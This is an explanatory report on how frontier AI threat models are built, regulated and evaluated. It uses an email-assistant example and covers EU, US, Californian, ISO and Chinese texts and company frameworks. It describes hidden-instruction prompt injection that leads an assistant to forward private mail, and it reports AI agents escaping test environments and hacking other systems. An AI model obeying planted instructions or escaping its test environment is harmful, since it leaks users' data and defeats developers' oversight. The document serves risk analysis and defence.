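# AI threat modelling without an agreed standard: who should take part, and how to tell whether a model is complete and accurate

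## What an AI threat model is and what depends on it

An AI threat model is a written account of how harm could come about through an AI system. It names a source, the resulting harm, and the steps between them. Threat modelling means producing and revising such an account. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use threat models to decide what to test and which safeguards to build, and regulators have started to ask for them. The practice came to AI from cybersecurity and national security without a common standard for how to do it.

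An entry in a threat model has five parts: the thing that needs protection, the source of the threat, the pathway, the assumptions and the harm. The source may be a criminal, an accident or the AI system itself. The pathway is one sequence of steps from a starting condition to the harm, and the assumptions are the conditions under which those steps would work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to write down which tools, skills and resources an attack needs and how able the attackers are, from novices to well-resourced professional groups. The attackers' ability matters because an AI model that adds nothing to a professional's abilities may still help a novice a great deal.

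A threat scenario describes a pathway with a particular actor, target and setting. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sketch one in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses at small and medium-sized businesses, generate malicious software and write convincing phishing messages, which trick recipients into letting the attackers in. The group then holds the business to ransom. AI reduces the time and expertise the criminals need at each step, so attacks become more frequent and more of them succeed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed scenario should also mark where existing barriers might hold or fail. In this example, the barriers would include spam filters, wary employees and file backups.

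A risk model is a threat model with added estimates of likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues argue that the scenarios in a threat model and the estimates are each of limited use alone, because people cannot settle a trade-off without estimates or get a full picture of the risk without scenarios. Older industries use both. For example, Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers typically set no such figure, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

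### Threats to a system and threats from it

In cybersecurity, threat modelling deals with threats to a system. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence for selected data within a system. The threat is anyone who wants to steal, alter or destroy those data.

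Frontier AI developers often use "threat modelling" in a different sense. The Frontier Model Forum defines it as a process for anticipating how various actors might use frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and for mapping the ways they could do so. This kind of threat modelling aims to protect society from harm done using the AI system. Ziosi and colleagues note in a footnote that people in frontier AI risk management sometimes use the term for mapping out an AI system's consequences for society at large. They say this is far from its original meaning in cybersecurity, where the threats are to the system and the consequences fall on its stakeholders.

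Even careful reference works mix the two senses. Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling in a table as a process for identifying threats and vulnerabilities to a system, then illustrate it with developers who anticipate misuse of their own models. The danger is that two teams can both truthfully report that they have done threat modelling, even though their threat models share no pathways.

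Sources also disagree about whether a threat requires an adversary. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for the part of risk modelling in which an adversary intends harm, though they acknowledge that other sources include threats without an adversary. The wider usage suits AI better, because an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended.

Some pathways belong to both senses. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Threat models of advanced AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Here the AI system is the source of the threat, and the computers it runs on need protection.

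### An assistant that reads and sends email

The table gives examples of threats involving a general-purpose assistant that can read a user's email and send messages in the user's name. Two are threats to the assistant and two are threats from it. A real threat model would have many more entries.

| Threat | What needs protection | Source | Pathway | Assumption | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the assistant: hidden instructions | The user's mailbox | An outsider who sends the user a message | The message contains text the user does not notice; the assistant takes it as a command and forwards private mail | The assistant cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from text it happens to read | Private information leaks |
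| To the assistant: stolen access | The key that lets the assistant into the mailbox | A thief who breaks into the company that stores the key | The thief uses the key to read mail and reset passwords | The key works from any computer | The user loses control of other accounts |
| From the assistant: help with fraud | Strangers' savings | A user with criminal aims | The assistant picks targets, writes to each one personally and keeps up the correspondence for weeks | Lack of time, more than lack of skill, used to limit the fraudster | Victims lose money |
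| From the assistant: unwanted action | People the user deals with | The assistant itself | While it clears a backlog, the assistant sends a confidential contract to the wrong person | The user does not check messages before they go out | A breach of confidence that nobody intended |

A security team using the term in its older sense would probably find the threats in the top two rows but might never look for the others. A team that counted only threats that involve an adversary would miss the one in the bottom row. Hidden instructions can also belong to more than one category, because an assistant that obeys a stranger's message can forward it to everyone in the address book and become a threat to other people as well.

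The evidence behind the rows can differ a good deal. For fraud, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI-generated content in scams is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. This evidence is enough to include the pathway in a threat model, but it provides little support for the numbers in a risk model.

### From the threat model to tests, thresholds and safeguards

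OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy on severe risks, describes how a threat model leads to action. For each area the company tracks most closely (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research), it maintains a threat model that identifies specific severe harms. From these it derives capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards. Staff then build or adopt tests, usually called evaluations, that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. If the company has not yet worked out adequate safeguards for a model at the "Critical" threshold, it commits to halting further development.

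Where a developer sets a threshold depends on what, according to its threat model, is holding attackers back. OpenAI sets its High threshold for cybersecurity at the point where a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises finding the steps that most obstruct an attacker and directing safety resources towards keeping the model from making those steps easier.

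The same reasoning applies to the email assistant. Suppose its threat model lists time as the fraudster's bottleneck. Testers would then naturally compare how many deceptive conversations one person can keep up at once with and without the assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift, the extra success or speed that access to an AI system gives someone. The threshold might be the point at which one person can do the work of a whole fraud ring, and the safeguards might include limits on bulk sending and a monitor for repeated approaches to strangers. If the threat model listed fluent writing as the bottleneck instead, testers would grade single messages, and a limit on bulk sending might not occur to anyone. For the entry on hidden instructions, testers would plant messages containing such instructions in a mailbox and count how often the assistant obeys them, and the developer might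 require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything.

These decisions can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company's new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. The threshold was already in the 2025 framework, so a few lines that a team wrote about how cyberattacks might become catastrophic now set conditions on a product's release.

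A weakness of this arrangement is that capability thresholds stand in for risk but measure only what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that they often leave out external factors such as the threat landscape. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be a likelihood and an amount of harm. If the email assistant scores high on a phishing test, that score alone is not enough to estimate how much money people will lose. The loss also depends on how many criminals use the assistant, how good the spam filters are and how quickly banks stop suspicious payments. A developer therefore needs the threat model both to choose the tests and to interpret the results.

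### A pathway that nobody wrote down

Suppose the developer's threat model for the email assistant covers malicious software and break-ins but leaves out fraud. Nobody asks what limits a fraudster, so nobody sets a threshold for fraud. The evaluation team builds tests only for the thresholds it has, so it never runs the test of many simultaneous deceptive conversations. Without a test result to justify a monitor for bulk approaches to strangers, the safeguards team does not buy one. The developer then publishes a report in which the assistant stays below every threshold. Every statement in the report is correct, but the first evidence that the threat model should have covered fraud comes from victims.

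Nothing in the paperwork would have revealed it earlier. A failed test leaves a record, whereas a test that nobody thought of leaves none.

Developers draw this boundary in different places. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Meta's include widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale. Microsoft's mention phishing at a middle level of risk. The entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mention neither. The comparison covers only thresholds on which there is consensus, so an entry that omits fraud does not prove that the company ignores it.

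In OpenAI's case, part of the explanation is that the company counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most email fraud falls far below that threshold, and the company says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. OpenAI made a similar choice about persuasion risks. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would handle them outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

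A written exclusion of this kind is better than an oversight because outsiders can see it and dispute it. But as with an oversight, the excluded risk does not get the framework's thresholds or the tests and safeguards that depend on them. Someone has to check separately whether the risk is handled equally well elsewhere.

### Who takes part, and how anyone can tell

Anyone who relies on a threat model needs to know who should take part in making it and how to tell whether it is complete and accurate. These questions need separate answers, because consulting experts does not prove that the resulting model is sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commended one developer for bringing outside experts into its threat modelling exercises, but scored it only 25% for third-party validation of its risk models, because outside experts should also review the final threat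 models. Outside experts also inform the threat models at OpenAI, while an internal group of company leaders reviews and approves them.

If the wrong people take part, the threat model lacks what the absent people know. A security engineer is likely to think of hidden instructions in an email, but it may take a fraud investigator to explain how a scammer keeps a victim writing back for weeks, and an office worker to point out that busy people approve drafts without reading them.

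Completeness is how fully a threat model covers the pathways that matter for the decision it serves. Accuracy is how closely its steps, assumptions and estimates match the world. Ziosi and colleagues list making risk models comprehensive enough as a problem on which there is no scientific or technical consensus.

A threat model can include every important pathway and still be badly wrong about one of them. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a simple phishing model that treats each attempt as independent, although attackers learn from their failures. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of 500 attempts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If the attacker learns enough from the first 100 failures to triple the chance of success on each of the remaining 400, the overall chance rises to about 73%. A developer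 who accepted the lower figure might decide that a safeguard was not worth paying for. Overrating a pathway may also lead a developer to pay for monitoring it does not need, or to hold back a useful product.

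## What laws, standards and company frameworks ask for

A developer building a threat model in December 2026 has one law to consider in the European Union, another in California, and a larger number of voluntary guidelines, standards and pledges. Most of these texts call for a list of risks, and a few call for a description of the pathways from an AI model to a harm. They leave the method largely to the developer, and none contains a test for whether a threat model is complete.

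Much of the field still relies on voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the world's risk management frameworks are immature and short of quantitative benchmarks.

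### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Act is binding, but companies choose whether to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account yet of what the EU expects from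 frontier developers.

Signatories first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on past incidents, near misses and information about similar models, and keep the risks that qualify as systemic. They must also cover four risks even if their own search did not find them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

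For each risk, signatories write scenarios and then carry out "systemic risk modelling", which the Code defines as specifying the pathways through which the risk might materialise. According to the glossary, people often call this threat modelling, but the Code avoids the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories estimate probability and severity in a separate step, where a label such as "moderate" is enough.

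The Code contains little guidance on how to do the modelling. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice, but the Code names no such method. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate". The developer of the email assistant could write one scenario about manipulating voters and none about defrauding pensioners, and argue that one scenario was appropriate. It would have to record its key decisions for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, but the AI Office would have no agreed list of scenarios to compare with the developer's.

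The Code sets stricter requirements for who tests an AI model than for who takes part in threat modelling. It offers expert panels, lay interviews and community consultations as examples of how signatories may gather background information. Teams that test the model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work can indicate. Independent external evaluators, with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, must also test it. A signatory can meet all these requirements without showing its scenarios to any outsider before testing begins, although it reports the results of the modelling to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market.

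A company is exempt from external testing in two cases. The first is when it has searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and must have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario. If its threat model misses such a scenario, the company may therefore skip the external testing that might have revealed the gap.

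The Code does more to keep a threat model up to date. In their report to the AI Office, companies must describe their assumptions about how people will use the model and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for its safety would no longer hold. They must revise the report after a serious incident or near miss that materially undermines that case, and generally every six months for their most capable models. When they set a safety margin, they must account for uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer that has underestimated a risk before should therefore set a wider margin, though the Code gives no formula for how much wider.

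The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft by the research organisation METR, gives developers a worked template. It is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code and partly on California's law.

### Whether the EU's rules reach tests before release

Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing because of an exemption for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

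The text of the Act offers some support to both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it planned a closed test and that contact with the outside world was an accident. Against this, the European Commission's Code treats risk assessment as continuous throughout a model's life, including development before release, and its rules on reporting serious incidents cover cyberattacks. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

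If the exemption holds, a developer has less legal reason to include in its threat model the ways a model could do damage during safety tests.

### American guidance and California's law

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for people from several disciplines to take part in mapping a system's context, and for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The *Generative AI Profile*, which NIST added in 2024, lists twelve risks and about 200 suggested actions. The two documents can help a developer list risks, but neither contains a step-by-step procedure for working out a pathway. In July 2025 the White House called on NIST to revise the framework, so developers that rely on it should state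 which version they followed.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) comes closest to instructions for building a threat model. Before training, the developer studies "proxy models", models already in use with similar capabilities, to forecast what the new one will be able to do. The developer then writes threat profiles. Each profile identifies the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself.

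For fraud with the email assistant, the chain of tasks might be choosing victims, writing to them, keeping up the correspondence, and collecting and hiding the money. The assistant would help a great deal with the early tasks and perhaps very little with the last one. Laying out the chain shows where the criminal still needs accomplices. A single capability can need more than one profile, since a criminal group and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws quite differently.

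AI 800-1 also has the most direct provisions on completeness and accuracy. It recommends that developers use real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps, and document how they selected the profiles and judged their coverage adequate. It also recommends comparing past risk predictions with the actual impact of proxy models, where that information is relevant and accessible. The guidance gives no criterion for "adequate", so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same list of profiles. It also excludes accidents, such as an assistant sending a confidential contract to the wrong person.

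NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk has never been finalised. NIST presents the second draft, from January 2025, as voluntary best practice, revised after comments from more than 70 experts. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the second round of comments as being processed since 15 March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the directives behind the draft.

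California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds, apply safeguards and use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law prescribes no method of threat modelling and no independent audit. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with a vague framework therefore runs less risk of violating it.

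SB 53 also sets a high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Most email fraud would not meet this threshold or OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government more outside scrutiny than California's law requires. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026.

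Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor who starts work in December will have no minimum standards from the Accord for at least part of the first month. It matters more whether the standards will cover threat models, because good controls cannot make up for a pathway missing from a threat model.

### International standards and China's framework

The standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC are older and more general. ISO 31000 (2018) advises organisations of any kind to set the context, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat their risks, and to keep reviewing the result in consultation with those affected. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts this process to AI. IEC 31010 (2019) catalogues risk assessment techniques, including fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing those of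 others. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO 31000 defines risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives. A company that applied it narrowly to the email assistant might list the damage that fraud would do to its reputation but overlook the savings that victims would lose. ISO/IEC 23894 makes this oversight less likely by adding effects on individuals and society. IEC 31010 helps a team choose a technique, but a team that chooses fault trees still has to decide which failures to start from.

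A Chinese national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It groups risks by whether they arise from the technology, its use or its wider effects on society, and pairs them with countermeasures, but it gives developers no procedure for tracing how a particular harm would come about.

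Most of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in China, and its assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026.

The table compares the main texts.

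| Text | Legal force | Method | Participants | Completeness | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Scenarios, then pathways, by an unnamed "state of the art" method | Outside evaluators for model tests; expert and lay consultation optional | Four compulsory risks plus the company's own search | Report to the AI Office; regular updates |
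| NIST framework and profile | Voluntary | Four broad functions and a list of twelve risks | Several disciplines; assessors who did not build the system | No set test | Regular assessment |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Threat profiles with actor, tasks, capabilities and harm | Experts recommended | Written account of why coverage is adequate | Past predictions against actual impact |
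| ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, IEC 31010 | Voluntary | General process and a catalogue of techniques | Consultation with stakeholders | No set test | Monitoring and review |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | The company's choice, which it must describe | The company must describe its use of third parties | No set test | Published summaries; fines for breaking its own framework |
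| China's framework 2.0 | Guidance | Risk taxonomy with countermeasures | Roles for developers, providers and users | No set test | General calls for testing and monitoring |

### How the large developers say they do it

The official texts leave a lot open, so much depends on companies' own practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes threat modelling as work that developers share with independent researchers and specialists. Companies do some of it in-house, commission studies, collaborate with universities and draw on published findings.

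Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start from a capability and ask what harm it could lead to. The Forum recommends doing both. For the email assistant, one analyst would work backwards from an emptied savings account, and another forwards from the ability to write thousands of personal messages. Analysts then examine the promising areas through forecasts, surveys, workshops, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an attack might unfold.

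Most risks never reach this stage. The Forum considers frontier safety frameworks especially suitable for risks that AI makes materially worse, that have a credible pathway to severe, large-scale harm, and that could cause harm suddenly or irreversibly. All members cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI. Only some also look for unknown or emerging risks.

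The resulting scenarios shape the tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example in which experts believe that novices can't make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skill. Testers then examine whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. A more expensive option is to simulate a long stretch of the pathway to a weapon, have some novices attempt it with the model and others without, and compare their success. This depends less on whether the experts identified the right obstacle, but they still have to choose a realistic pathway.

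Frontier Model Forum members differ in their practice even in cybersecurity, where the methods are oldest. All members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but in February 2026 the Forum reported only that "several" had built threat modelling for AI-enabled cyberattacks into their risk management. Several thresholds depend on whether uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", terms that have no shared definition. The frameworks concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, who may be able to do the most harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first, which is a reason to give them lower priority but not to leave them out of the threat model.

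Developers also measure risk from different starting points. Some compare a model with a fixed historical standard, and others with the tools already available. The second approach avoids penalising a company for abilities that criminals can get elsewhere. But if every company measures itself against a competitor's latest release, total risk can rise while each new model adds only a little. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

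These reports are useful evidence of what the companies regard as good practice, but weaker evidence of what any one company does, because the Forum represents these companies and reports mostly on them as a group. For example, a reader cannot learn from the reports which members held a tabletop exercise last year, or whether the exercise led to any changes.

### How the published frameworks score

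*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI that first appeared in December 2025, examined each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, and gave each group equal weight.

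They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. They gave phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm promises. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with the scoring.

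| Company | Overall score | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's commitments.

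Risk identification includes the criteria on risk modelling. These cover whether a company uses and publishes risk models, updates them with the findings of red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system fail), prioritises the most severe and probable risks, and has a third party validate the models. Meta scored highest on this part, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The others ranged from 4% to 29%.

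Meta earned its score by committing to map causal pathways and by publishing a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, then steals secrets or demands a ransom. xAI set out five concrete steps in using AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The researchers considered this list the best published example in the industry.

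No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. None scored above 10% on feeding red-team findings back into those models, or on having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Anthropic stood out on outside validation because it expected independent checks of the threat modelling behind its security measures, but it made no such commitment for its main risk areas. These frameworks usually provide no routine way to find a missing pathway.

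Few companies connected their threat models convincingly to their thresholds either. The researchers looked for an argument that the safeguards at each threshold would keep the remaining risk within the company's stated limit. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it linked its security levels to reasoning about what thieves could do with a stolen model. Half the companies scored 10% or less.

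The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. xAI came second on risk modelling but scored only 5% on risk treatment, so a good description of a pathway does not imply safeguards against it. Other evaluators rank companies differently when they count more than the frameworks. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

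The two highest scores are a poor guide to what Anthropic and OpenAI promise now. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and released version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026.

Company frameworks do not always get stronger when they are revised. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released its Grok 4 model, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft's thresholds.

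## Setting the scope and choosing a method

Before a team lists any threats, it has to decide what to examine and how to look for threats. The scope determines which threats belong in the threat model, and the method affects which of them the team will think of. Laws and standards leave both choices largely to developers, so two competent teams can produce very different threat models of the same email assistant.

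### What to include

A developer can study an AI model alone or the product that people use. Studying the model alone takes less work, because one model may power hundreds of products, many from other companies. But it can miss risks that arise from a product's tools, such as a model with email access sending a contract to the wrong person. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concentrates on whole systems, including tools and interfaces. Under Meta's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, evaluators likewise test a model with the tools available in the planned release.

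Product boundaries are often unclear, though. The email assistant may combine one company's model with another's mailbox and a third's calendar. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standardised way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them. A threat that arises where two companies' products meet can easily be missing from both companies' threat models.

The team also has to decide whether to cover misuse, accidents, the AI's own conduct, or all three. It needs someone who can think like a criminal to cover misuse, and someone who knows how people work in practice to cover accidents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes how users commonly overestimate the AI, use its output for unsuitable purposes, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot. To cover the AI's own conduct, the team has to consider what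 the AI could do with its access without being asked.

One event can have any of these causes. If private mail reaches an outsider, a criminal may have planted an instruction, the user may have made a careless request, or the assistant may have misjudged who should see the mail. A filter for planted instructions would help only in the first case, so a team that models misuse alone may wrongly believe it has dealt with every cause of leaks.

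Harm can begin before an AI model is released, but some teams' threat models cover only public release. The AI agents that got out of test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI did so without a release. Meta says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from internal use and, where appropriate, send the authorities a summary. Public release exposes a model to far more people, and care matters most with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer cannot recall such a model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

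The last choice is whether to model only catastrophic harm or all harm. Meta restricts its framework to catastrophic outcomes and handles other risks elsewhere. There is a good case for concentrating on the worst harms, because experts are scarce and some disasters can't be reversed. But a team often learns how severe a harm could be only by tracing the pathway to it. One fraudulent email is a minor crime, but an assistant that keeps up ten thousand deceptions at once may do much more serious harm. A quick review of many harms, followed by detailed work on a few, reduces the risk of discarding a pathway before anyone understands it.

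### Methods from security

STRIDE, which engineers at Microsoft devised in the late 1990s, is a set of six threat categories for finding attacks on software. A team using it draws a diagram of how data move through the system and marks the trust boundaries, where data pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The team then works through the six categories at each boundary.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example for the email assistant |
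|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief with a stolen key poses as the user |
| Tampering | Changing data or instructions without permission | A stranger's message slips in a command |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | The user disowns an order, and no log shows who wrote it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The assistant forwards private mail |
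| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of long messages uses up the assistant's capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Someone who can only send mail gets the assistant to reset a password |

AI makes the trust boundaries harder to draw. Microsoft explains that traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system receives instructions and content in a single stream and may act on either. The assistant could therefore treat any message it reads as a command.

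In *ADMIn*, Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss describe STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE in which the team works out how each information asset used in development could fail and then sorts the failures into STRIDE's six categories. They suggest that an asset-centred approach may suit companies that build AI products better than organisations that buy them. A buyer of the email assistant, for instance, probably cannot inspect its training data.

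An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it down into ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one of the steps under an OR branch, but all of the steps under an AND branch. For example, an attacker who wants to read the user's mail can steal the access key OR plant hidden instructions. Stealing the key requires breaking into the company that stores it AND using the key before it expires. Defenders only have to block one step under an AND branch, but must block every alternative under an OR branch. Keys that expire quickly would hinder an attacker who steals one, but not an attacker who plants hidden instructions.

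Analysts can also work from a catalogue. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, which classifies attacks on AI systems the way its older ATT&CK catalogue classifies cyberattacks. A team goes down the list and considers whether each technique would work against its own product, so it doesn't have to work out known attacks from scratch. However, Zhang observes that such catalogues describe what attackers have already done, so they are less useful for unprecedented harms. Jackson and colleagues add that nothing equivalent to ATT&CK exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

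Wider lists partly fill the gap. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) designed the catalogue of risk sources in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* for use as a checklist, but they warn against assuming it is exhaustive.

### Methods from safety engineering

Safety engineers can begin their analysis without assuming an attacker. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each part of a process and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find departures from the design. For the recipients of an email, "no" could mean that a message never arrives, "more" that a private reply goes to a whole department, and "less" that a thread drops the one person who needed to know. "Other than", another standard guideword, could mean that a contract goes to the wrong inbox. The procedure is tedious, but it makes people consider dull failures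 that they would probably skip when brainstorming.

Fault trees use the same AND and OR logic as attack trees, but the top event is an accident or failure, and the branches can include human error and bad luck. Suppose the top event is that a confidential contract reaches the wrong person. For this to happen, the assistant must choose the wrong address AND the user must miss the mistake. The assistant might choose the wrong address because two contacts share a name OR because an old thread includes an outsider.

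Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the accident. Here there are two: a shared name with no effective check, and an outsider on the thread with no effective check. Because the failed check appears in both, an approval screen could guard against both. But people who see too many approval requests start to click through them, so the team should also add branches under the failed check for the reasons it might fail.

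An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. If the assistant obeys a hidden instruction to forward mail, a filter may stop the message. If the filter fails, a monitor may cut off access after the first few messages. If the monitor fails too, the attacker may copy the whole mailbox. The tree has three endings, from no leak to the loss of the whole mailbox, and shows the team where a late safeguard would still limit the damage.

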